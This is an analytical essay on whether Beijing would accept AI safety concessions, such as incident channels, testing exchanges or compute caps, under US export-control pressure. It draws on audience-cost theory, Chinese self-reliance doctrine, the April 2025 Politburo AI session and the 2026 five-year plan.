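# Beijing's aversion to appearing to yield to American pressure on technology

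## What Beijing might be asked to concede on AI, and under what pressure

In September 2026, China and the United States, the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, agreed to hold a formal dialogue on its risks. Washington had by then been restricting the technology that companies may sell to China for eight years. Chinese leaders say the purpose is to hold China back, and the Communist Party has adopted a doctrine of self-reliance, under which China must be able to develop and make critical technologies itself. This history gives some reason to expect that conceding anything on AI to Washington would hurt Chinese leaders politically at home. It is harder to establish whether it would, and which concessions would do so.

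On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, President Xi Jinping still asked President Donald Trump for closer coordination on AI risk when they met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged that AI always remain "under human control" and does not mention chips. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen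 even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed unresolved.

In Shenzhen, it was Trump who was publicly reluctant, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Beijing did not walk away, although events that week gave it an excuse to, which suggests that it does not treat every step on AI safety as a surrender to American pressure. It has walked away on other subjects. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. Part of the explanation is probably that Xi was asking for little. A general call to coordinate commits nobody, whereas a serious agreement might contain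 specific steps, and these differ enormously in what they would demand of China.

### Safety concessions, from cheap to costly

A safety concession is any step Beijing takes in AI risk talks that limits, exposes or binds its own conduct. The cost of a step depends on how far it constrains what Chinese developers can build, how much foreigners learn from it, and how easily Beijing can reverse it. On those grounds six kinds of concession fall into a rough order:

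1. **Holding talks.** China gives up little and can stop when it likes. Talks exist: the two governments held a first AI session in September and set the next for November, although on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that session as forthcoming.
2. **An incident channel.** Each government would warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack, which means admitting to failures. The two sides agreed to create one in September, but they have not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
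3. **Exchanging testing methods.** Showing how one evaluates a model before release reveals something about what the model can do and what the evaluators miss. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected such exchanges, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026); the September agreement does not list them.
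4. **A pledge of human control.** A narrow one exists: in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Bessent have each endorsed the wider principle, but no joint pledge covers AI in general.
5. **Limits on capability or computing power.** These would cap how powerful AI systems may become or how much computing power developers may use to train them. None exists, and the dialogue comes "without a commitment to slow AI development", in the words of ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).
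6. **Foreign inspection.** Outsiders would visit data centres or examine models to check that China was keeping to a limit. None exists, and the published agenda does not mention it.

The order is debatable in places. Xi already offers human control as a principle, so he would concede nothing by repeating it, but a pledge that limited the Chinese military's choice of weapons could be a bigger concession than any exchange of test methods. There are also possible steps between exchanging methods and capping capability. In the Caixin piece, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Beijing might find that fairly easy. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion, so a requirement on both countries would partly match what China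 already does.

The hardest concessions on the list are mostly untested. The Straits Times noted that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. A president who does not want limits on American companies is unlikely to offer Xi a reciprocal cap. Xi has therefore had little occasion to refuse one, and his silence is weak evidence of what he would do.

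### How export controls work, and how they have tightened

An export control is formally a licence requirement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists goods, such as advanced chips and the tools for making them, that companies need permission to sell to certain places or buyers. For many Chinese buyers, the bureau presumes it will refuse. The requirement can depend on the product, its destination, its recipient or its intended use. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that the bureau often refuses. The rules also cover some goods made abroad. A chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence if the manufacturer used American software or equipment, which is why Chinese officials complain of "long-arm jurisdiction".

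The main measures since 2018, including several retreats, are these:

- **April 2018:** The Commerce Department bars American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, then lifts the ban in July.
- **August 2018:** Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act, which gives the controls a permanent legal basis.
- **May 2019:** The department puts Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, on the Entity List.
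- **May and August 2020:** It extends the Huawei restrictions to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.
- **December 2020:** It adds SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Entity List.
- **October 2022:** It requires licences for advanced AI chips, and for many tools to make advanced chips, across the whole of China.
- **October 2023:** It widens the rules to catch chips that the American company Nvidia had redesigned for Chinese buyers.
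- **December 2024:** It restricts high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List.
- **January 2025:** It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and in May announces that it will not enforce it.
- **April 2025:** It requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, and relents in the summer.
- **September 2025:** It extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspends the change in November under a trade truce.
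- **December 2025:** Trump says he will let Nvidia sell its stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a share of the revenue going to the US government.
- **November 2026:** The department restricts remote access to advanced chips.

Under the latest rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other places. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a model from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach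 the threshold. Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there might pass the chips on to China.

Beijing would see a cap on computing power differently now than it would have in 2017, because the United States already limits how much advanced computing Chinese companies can buy and, more recently, how much they can rent. If China agreed to limit its own computing power, it would be consenting to a kind of restriction it has denounced for years as unjust, even if the agreement bound American companies just as tightly.

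The division of labour in Washington makes the two policies harder to tell apart. Bessent leads the American side in the AI talks. The press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) In September, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). A Chinese official could easily cite these facts as evidence that American safety proposals are containment under another name.

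### Who decides in Beijing

The party's top leaders decide whether to make any major concession. Xi is the party's general secretary, the state president and the chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. He also chairs the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which sets the line that diplomats follow. The Politburo, which had 24 members when the party chose it in 2022, and its seven-member Standing Committee settle the most important policy questions. They do not publish their debates, so outsiders cannot say whether they would accept a proposed limit on computing power, or who would oppose it.

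The foreign ministry, which conducts diplomacy, represents China at the United Nations and answers journalists' questions, condemned the November rule. The commerce ministry handles trade negotiations and runs China's own export controls. The AI talks began on the trade side. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Vice-Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member, met Bessent for that round and that the two agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline.

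In talks that also cover tariffs, Chinese leaders could present a step on AI safety as one part of a bargain that brought tariff cuts, but critics could describe the same step as a concession China made to get them.

Responsibility for technology is divided among more bodies. The party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, sets overall direction. The science ministry funds research, the industry ministry supervises manufacturers, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, steers investment in computing infrastructure. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public. An incident channel would require little from most of these bodies. A cap on computing power would need their cooperation and would conflict with their main assignment of making China self-reliant, so bureaucratic resistance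 would probably grow with the size of the concession.

### What the public hears

The party's propaganda department tells news organisations what to cover and in what tone. The Cyberspace Administration makes online platforms delete posts and suppress topics. On sensitive matters, editors often have to reprint text from Xinhua, the state news agency. Officials can use this system to stir up anger at the United States or to calm it, and in November they did some of each. On 17 November, Xinhua published the foreign ministry's attack on the chip rule. Two days later, it published an account of Xi's friendly meeting with Trump that left the rule out. Four days before Washington filed the rule, an editorial by the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported the AI dialogue and accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting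 technology exports.

Selective reporting can also be milder than that. Reuters reported Bessent's speech of 10 November as a warning to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the United States and China. Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster part-owned by the Chinese state, left that warning out of its report, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), but included Bessent's praise for the two presidents' "great friendship".

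With these tools Beijing could present a modest concession as a Chinese initiative, or barely report it. But it does not control what Washington publishes. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House announced the September agreement a day before the Chinese government did, in almost the same words apart from "SI" for "AI". Foreign inspectors would be even harder to keep quiet. And senior officials and technology executives would know of a concession even if censors kept it out of the newspapers.

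### Reluctance to accept a limit, and reluctance to be seen accepting it

If Washington publicly demanded a cap on computing power, Beijing might refuse simply because it wants the computing power for economic growth or the armed forces, or because it doubts that the United States would keep its side of the bargain. Those objections would still hold if Brazil proposed the cap in a private meeting. Reluctance to be seen yielding, by contrast, could lead Beijing to reject even a limit that it thought harmless or useful. That reluctance should weaken if the same limit arrived as a Chinese proposal, in a United Nations text or by quiet agreement.

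Both motives predict a refusal in that imagined case, so a refusal would not show which motive was behind it. Better evidence comes from cases where a proposal's content stays roughly the same while the sponsor, the publicity or the level of American pressure changes. The Shenzhen meeting is one such case, though a weak one. Xi asked for coordination despite new pressure, which counts against the idea that any cooperation under pressure is too embarrassing, but few requests would have required Beijing to give up less.

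If Beijing objects mainly to appearing to yield, negotiators can do a good deal with wording, reciprocity and choice of forum. If it objects to the limit itself, better presentation will not help much, and the United States would have to offer something in return or find a way to prove its own compliance. Chinese officials say openly that they resent the export controls. The unresolved question is whether American pressure makes Beijing reject safety steps it would otherwise take, and how much a step must require it to give up before that happens.

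## Why yielding in public could cost a one-party government

A leader who threatens another country and then backs down can end up worse off at home than one who never made the threat. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. The usual version of the idea comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a public confrontation in which leaders decide, moment by moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down grows as the confrontation continues. This makes threats more believable, because a leader who would be punished for bluffing has less reason to bluff. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and he expected democracies to have the advantage.

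On that reasoning a Chinese leader, who faces no voters, should find it fairly easy to back down. Fearon distinguished the harm a leader suffers by giving up whatever is in dispute from the added harm of having first taken a public stand over it, and only the added harm is an audience cost. Beijing has denounced American export controls many times, but denouncing a restriction is different from vowing never to accept a capability limit, so Xi would not obviously be breaking his word if he accepted one.

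A leader who has made no threat might still look weak if he yields. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched international crises since 1945 for audience costs in the strict sense and found hardly any. They did find that the public cares about national honour, whether or not its leader has threatened anyone. In early April 1980, while Iran was holding American hostages, 71 percent of Americans agreed that the crisis made their country look "weak and helpless". President Jimmy Carter issued his public ultimatum more than a week later. Accepting a capability limit that Washington had demanded could produce a similar feeling in China, even if Beijing had not backed down from a threat. This broader cost of appearing to yield matters most for the AI talks, and it is harder to measure than the cost Fearon described, which comes from backing down after a public threat.

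### Who could punish a leader without elections

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that most authoritarian leaders face an audience, the senior officials whose support keeps them in office. She set three conditions for an audience cost. People at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must think worse of a leader who backs down from a threat than of one who never made it, and foreigners must be able to see the danger the leader is in.

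Officials find it difficult to act together against a leader. One who moves alone will probably lose his job or worse, so each waits to learn what the others will do. Even asking is dangerous if the leader controls the secret police. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB in 1964, and the plotters secured its cooperation before they removed him. Nearly all the other top officials kept their posts. Western newspapers had reported that Khrushchev faced criticism at home for withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, though his colleagues had many other complaints.

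Weeks tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If a government's threats are credible, its targets should fight back less often. She estimated that, in an otherwise typical dispute, a target would respond militarily to a single-party state about 27 percent of the time, the same as to a democracy. For a personalist regime, in which the leader controls the security services and senior appointments, the estimate was 48 percent. This is indirect evidence about a Chinese concession on AI, because Weeks measured how foreign governments reacted to threats rather than what happens to a leader who gives way. Her data also end before Xi took power.

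It is also doubtful that Xi's China still belongs with the single-party states. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2023), Xi has eliminated potential rivals, promotes people for personal loyalty and can change the tone of policy quickly. Czin's *Burying Deng* (2025) describes him as methodically breaking the norms that had constrained Chinese politics since Mao. If they are right, Weeks's argument implies that Xi could accept a good deal of embarrassment without much risk to his position.

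That inference is plausible but uncertain. A concession can hurt a leader without removing him from office. Weeks notes that he may have to spend resources to buy back the loyalty of dissatisfied officials. Her condition about foreign observers affects whether a threat is believable, not whether a concession hurts the leader. Xi would mind losing support among senior officials or generals even if nobody in Washington could see it.

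### Protests that Beijing permits or stops

Ordinary citizens may matter too. Weiss (2013) argued in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that nationalist protests let an authoritarian government show foreigners that it is vulnerable at home. Allowing protests is risky, because a crowd that begins by denouncing a foreign country may turn on its own government for being too soft, but suppressing them also hurts the government. Foreign governments can therefore learn something from whether Beijing allows a protest or suppresses it.

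Beijing has allowed nationalist protests at some times and repressed them at others. Weiss, in *Powerful patriots* (2014), records that it allowed anti-American demonstrations in 1999 but repressed them in 2001. It tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996. It had never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue nationalists cared about most.

The 2001 case comes closest to a concession under American pressure. A US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew. Weiss recounts in an interview with The Diplomat, *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), that students wanted to demonstrate, but the government forbade it while the two sides worked out a face-saving compromise over the crew's release. Beijing could evidently compromise with Washington when the public was angry, which counts against any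 strong claim that nationalism prevents it from doing so. But Weiss adds that the authorities have often damaged their patriotic credentials by stifling such protests.

Chinese negotiators who say that the public would never accept a limit on computing power could be reporting a real constraint or inventing one to get better terms. A nationalist activist told Weiss that the government uses protesters when it suits and suppresses them when it does not, so that it can "play the public opinion card". Negotiators could also make this claim without street protests. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, reconstructs the 2012 crisis over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, and concludes that a wave of online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines from resisting China's seizure of the reef.

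### How leaders keep a way out

If backing down would be politically damaging, a prudent leader will avoid promising not to do it. Snyder and Borghard point to earlier research on twentieth-century crises that found no threats that created a new commitment for the leader. Leaders usually warned of vague consequences and kept their options open. This vagueness seems to protect them. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, who found that people punish a leader more for retreating from an explicit threat than from an ambiguous one. Beijing's general complaints about coercion leave it more room to back down than an announced refusal to discuss computing power would.

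Leaders who do retreat can excuse it in various ways, several of which would fit an AI agreement. They can say that the case is unique and sets no precedent, that the other side gave something in return, or that they are deferring to neutral parties, as Beijing could if a cap came from the United Nations. They can also cite new information. A serious AI accident would give Chinese officials a reason to change position that was unrelated to American pressure.

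A government can also avoid appearing to yield by keeping its concessions secret. To end the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy publicly pledged that the United States would not invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He kept the Turkish promise secret because he did not want America's allies to think him an unreliable protector. The pledge on Cuba was less embarrassing. Chinese leaders could likewise decide which safety concessions to make public based on how they would look. However, Kennedy's secrecy also meant that Khrushchev could not show the Soviet public everything he had got for withdrawing. If Washington's side of an AI bargain were secret and Beijing's were not, the bargain would look more one-sided in China than it was.

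Snyder and Borghard studied crises in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, so their finding that audience costs are rare does not apply directly to Beijing. All research on this subject also faces the problem that leaders avoid acts they expect to be punished for. If Chinese leaders thought a concession would be ruinous, they would not make it, and researchers could not observe its effects.

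### Three explanations for a refusal

Beijing might turn down a capability limit because its leaders fear political damage at home, because they fear that giving way once would encourage Washington to demand more, or simply because they judge that the limit would harm China.

Fear of further demands is easy to confuse with fear of embarrassment because both are about looking weak, but they involve different audiences. Even if the Chinese public never learned of a concession, American officials would still learn from it that pressure works. Senator Richard Russell made this argument to Kennedy in 1962, warning that if he stalled over Cuba, Khrushchev would become surer that Americans were afraid to fight.

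Washington has tightened its controls on advanced chips several times since October 2022, so Beijing has some grounds for worry and would be hard to reassure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether audience costs could make an American promise of restraint credible when breaking it might bring the United States a decisive advantage over a rival. The gains could be much larger than the usual penalty for breaking one's word, and American voters might not punish a president who cheated an adversary to their benefit. The paper also cites a survey experiment by Takei (2025), who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, so the promise might be worth something. It also matters how long the benefits of giving way would last. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) argues that a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting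 peace to be stable. Beijing therefore has less reason to accept embarrassment for a truce that Washington might undo with its next chip rule.

The explanations lead to different expectations about what would change Beijing's mind:

| Main reason for refusing | Private instead of public terms | Mutual instead of one-sided terms | New wording, same obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political cost at home | Helps, if the main audience is the public | Helps: leaders can present an exchange between equals | Helps |
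| Fear of further demands | Helps little: Washington knows what it obtained | Helps: Washington has to pay as well | Helps little |
| Harm to China | No effect | Helps only if the American limit benefits China and China can check it | No effect |

Mutual terms could make a limit easier for Beijing to accept whatever its reason for refusing a one-sided one, so accepting them would be poor evidence of its motive. Its response to private or reworded terms would be better evidence. If Beijing rejected a limit in public but accepted it quietly, or under a Chinese title, the natural explanation would be that it feared political damage at home.

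The test is harder to apply in practice. Outsiders seldom hear of private offers, and Beijing might reject one because it feared the embarrassment of a leak. Leaders can also mislead others about their motives. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he agreed to a territorial swap with China. Snyder and Borghard think the remark was disingenuous, because they believe Nehru was too secure to fall over a swap and did not want to compromise anyway. Much the same doubt would apply to a Chinese official who said privately that he was unable to compromise.

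### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows when presentation can decide the outcome. The numbers here are invented and the units arbitrary. Suppose Washington proposes a cap on computing power, and Chinese leaders weigh it as follows:

net gain = S − L − (v × k)

S is the safety benefit of a deal to China, and L is the capability China loses by it. k is the harm from appearing to yield if everyone at home knew of the deal. v is the deal's visibility, which runs from 0 if nobody notices it to 1 if it is fully public.

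Suppose S is 10, L is 6 and k is 8. The cap itself would leave China better off by 4, but in full view the deal is worth 10 − 6 − 8 = −4, so Beijing refuses. Quiet terms that reduce v to 0.25 cut the political damage to 2, so the deal is worth +2 and Beijing accepts. The deal breaks even at v = 0.5. Alternatively, the United States could accept the same cap, so that the deal looked like an exchange. If that reduced k to 3, the deal would be worth +1 even in full view.

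If L is 12 instead, the cap does China more harm than good even without any political damage. The net gain is −2 even if the deal stays secret, so no way of presenting it would make it worthwhile.

*Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* includes a model in which citizens can see that their leader has settled a dispute but cannot see the details. This assumption is realistic, since the Chinese public might know that an AI agreement existed without knowing what it required.

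The formula overstates the value of quiet diplomacy in at least two ways. It leaves out the fear of further demands, which would lower the deal's value by an amount that does not shrink as v falls. If that amount were 3, the quiet deal would fall from +2 to −1. The formula also treats S as fixed, but a secret cap would probably be harder to verify and so provide less safety. Mutual terms would raise S, because a limit on American developers would also reduce risks to China.

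### Whether censorship can remove the cost

The main objection to this argument is that Beijing controls the media, so it could lower v by barely reporting a concession and lower k by presenting it as a Chinese initiative. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, argues that audience costs depend on whether citizens can learn enough about a policy to know that they would not have wanted it. They often cannot learn this where the state runs the media. Chinese writing on the subject gives the objection some support. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China’s International Relations Discourse* reviews this writing and finds that most authors think internet users and the mass media have limited influence over the foreign policy agenda, and that official texts stress guiding public opinion.

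The objection is strong for small concessions, since few people would notice an exchange of testing methods even if newspapers reported it. It is weaker for a capability limit, because managing opinion has risks of its own. The same Chinese authors call public sentiment a double-edged sword. *Gripped by Fear* (Stevens, 2025) describes patriotic internet users who criticise the government for not being tough enough abroad, but does not treat this as a wholesale rejection of the system. Weiss found that when the government is heavy-handed in orchestrating protest and propaganda, both liberals and nationalists resent it. Survey experiments in China, including those in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (Li and Chen, 2021), test whether ordinary people disapprove of backing down at all.

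Calming the public also weakens Beijing's bargaining position, because once it has shown that it can quiet public anger, it cannot so easily tell American negotiators that this anger prevents it from signing. Nor can Beijing easily reverse years of propaganda about American containment in the week it signs an agreement. The more often officials have called American limits unjust, the more they would have to explain.

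Censorship is least useful against regime insiders, the audience that Weeks considered most important, because they would know of a concession anyway. The officials who run China's computing programme would have to implement a cap, and the generals would want to know whether it applied to them. If Xi has anything to fear from these insiders, he would have to persuade or compensate them.

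## What party documents say about self-reliance, development and security

The officials Xi would have to win over already work under written instructions to make China self-reliant in technology. Those instructions don't rule out limits on AI, so Xi could accept a limit without contradicting himself. For more than a decade, he has told the party to stop depending on foreigners for important technology, and a country can do that while restricting what it builds.

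### How self-reliance became doctrine

Self-reliance was a slogan under Mao, and Xi applied the idea to advanced technology before Washington introduced its current export controls. In March 2013, the month he became president, he said in a speech that a country could safeguard its economy and defence only by "mastering the core technology in one's own hands" (quoted in Nikkei Asia, 2026). American pressure therefore cannot be the whole reason for the policy, and Beijing would probably keep it even if the controls were lifted.

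Xi (2016), in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, called core internet technology China's greatest "vital gate" (*mingmen*, also translated as "lifeline"). He said that a company that imports its critical components is building a house on another person's foundation, and that China could not buy core technology. But he also criticised people who wanted to shake off foreign technology altogether and start afresh. He gave officials a lot of room for judgement by asking them to work out which technologies China could import if they were secure, which it should import and improve, which it could develop with foreigners, and which it had to develop alone.

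Xi returned to the subject in a speech in April 2018, days after Washington cut off ZTE's American suppliers. He "gave no ground", according to New America's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center*. In May he told a gathering of China's leading scientists that China cannot get core technologies by asking, buying or begging (*yao bu lai, mai bu lai, tao bu lai*). The party's theory journal, Qiushi, printed the May speech three years later. In the English translation, *Strive to Become the World’s Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), he names machine tools, high-end chips and basic software among the bottlenecks, and says that China can "absolutely not go forward with closed doors".

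Party bodies then turned the speeches into formal policy. In October 2020 a plenum, or full meeting, of the Central Committee made technological self-reliance the "strategic support" (*zhanlüe zhicheng*) for national development. At the Party Congress of October 2022, Xi called for faster progress towards "high-level" self-reliance and for victory in the battle over core technologies. The congress opened nine days after Washington restricted exports of AI chips to all of China, although officials had been drafting his report for months. The party set up its Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023.

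### "Development is the greatest security"

Another of Xi's slogans, that development is the greatest security, appears to leave less room for limits on AI. It seems to imply that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. A government that believed this would think that slowing its AI developers endangered the country, however risky their models were.

Xi (2014), in *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation*, told Asian governments meeting in Shanghai that "for most Asian countries, development means the greatest security" (*fazhan jiushi zuida anquan*). He also called it the "master key" to the region's security problems. Jamestown Foundation's *Development is the Key to Peace* interprets this to mean that Asian countries care most about trade and growth, so their territorial disputes are secondary. The slogan also suited China's interests. As Jamestown Foundation's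 *A Clash of Security Concepts* points out, if development is security, then China, the largest trading partner of most countries in the region, is also the region's main provider of security.

In the same speech Xi called security "the precondition for development". He has also treated the two as mutually dependent when speaking about technology, saying in 2016 that they "must progress in step". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, gives them equal weight (*fazhan he anquan bingzhong*). Neither the slogan nor its converse appears in the official account of the Politburo's 2025 session on AI. Anyone in China who opposes a capability limit can cite them, but presenting them as Xi's rule for AI would go beyond this evidence.

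The instruction to coordinate development with *anquan* is vague, partly because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official could use it to justify testing models for dangerous behaviour, or replacing American chips before Washington cuts them off. Chinese and American officials could therefore agree that AI *anquan* is important while having quite different priorities.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

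On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. An expert lectures at these sessions, and Xi then gives his own views. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, the preparations can take months and include three dress rehearsals, and the leader generally uses the sessions to broadcast views he already holds. The official summary is therefore good evidence of what Xi wanted officials to hear.

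Xi put self-reliance first, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He told the party to master high-end chips and foundational software, and to build an "autonomously controllable" (*zizhu kekong*) AI system, meaning one free of foreign control. He wanted China to "win superiority" in AI, but he also warned that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

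Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented" and that the summary has a whole paragraph on safety, where such documents usually have a sentence or two. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was more struck by the continuity with earlier party messages. Xi did not mention large language models or superintelligence, or say which risks he had in mind.

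ChinaTalk pointed out that the party promised an AI safety oversight system in July 2024 but had made little visible progress on it by the following spring. But planners did repeat the 2025 warning's language about monitoring, early warning and emergency response in the five-year plan of March 2026.

### The five-year plan of March 2026

On 12 March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for ministries and local governments from 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, counts 30, presumably by a different method, but also finds that AI has become much more prominent.

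Under the plan, China is to become self-reliant in high-performance chips, computing infrastructure and foundational software, and then use AI to raise productivity across the economy. Planners also want to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. They mention "exploring pathways towards AGI development", though the Chinese term for AGI (artificial general intelligence) can also mean "general AI" more loosely. The wording, which aisafetychina considers deliberately cautious, commits Beijing to no date or particular route.

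The plan also contains more on safety than its predecessor. It calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for managing risk throughout an AI system's life. The only risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, whereas an incident channel between governments would presumably be for something worse, such as a model that helped attackers disable a power grid.

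Observers read the plan's tone differently. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary, found the plan "remarkably subdued" about AI given the industry's success. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted its promise of "extraordinary measures" and reported that many researchers noticed an air of confidence. These impressions could both be right if Beijing is confident about using AI in factories and offices but undecided about how far to pursue the most powerful systems. In that case, a limit on only the most powerful systems would interfere with less of the plan than a limit on computing in general.

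### Money, contracts and careers

The state has put a great deal of money into this doctrine. Local and central governments set up an average of 238 new state venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). After the government published a national AI plan in 2017, it steered this funding system towards AI. In May 2024 the state created its third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in the DigiChina forum that some major banks also aim to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 percent, and that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

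These figures suggest how many people now have a stake in expansion, though it would be wrong to add them together, since the fund is an investment, the loans have to be repaid, and much of the lending has nothing to do with AI. The head of the state planning agency expects AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030.

Procurement gives Chinese suppliers customers while their products are still inferior. Xi argued in 2016 that new Chinese products would naturally have problems and would improve only if people used them. In April 2025 he listed government procurement among the tools for supporting AI, and the five-year plan supports government purchases of computing services. Since January 2026, government buyers have deducted 20 percent from the price of Chinese-made goods when comparing bids. A Chinese-made server priced at 115,000 yuan counts as 92,000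 and beats an import at 100,000. Foreign companies that manufacture in China can qualify too, so this rule favors local production more than Chinese ownership.

Officials have personal reasons to be seen supporting the leader's priorities, because their superiors set targets and decide promotions. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how provincial leaders publicly declared their alignment with Xi's instructions soon after the April 2025 session. How much an AI target counts towards any one promotion is harder to establish, but local governments have behaved as if targets mattered. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that they rushed to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers.

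A cap on computing power would mean telling these officials to stop doing what they had been rewarded for. Beijing is already doing a mild version of this. Schaefer interprets the plan's call for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure as an attempt to regain control over where data centres go. Beijing wants to waste less of its limited supply of chips, so this is not a precedent for a safety limit, but it suggests that the central government could make local officials build less.

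### The limits Beijing already sets

Beijing has often restricted its own technology companies, sometimes at great expense. During a crackdown that began in 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. They also wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), these rules and a draft regulation on generative AI required developers to file with a government registry a description of how they trained their algorithms. More recent national rules on AI that simulates a human personality and offers sustained emotional interaction prohibit seven categories of conduct, according to a University of Cologne blog on Chinese law.

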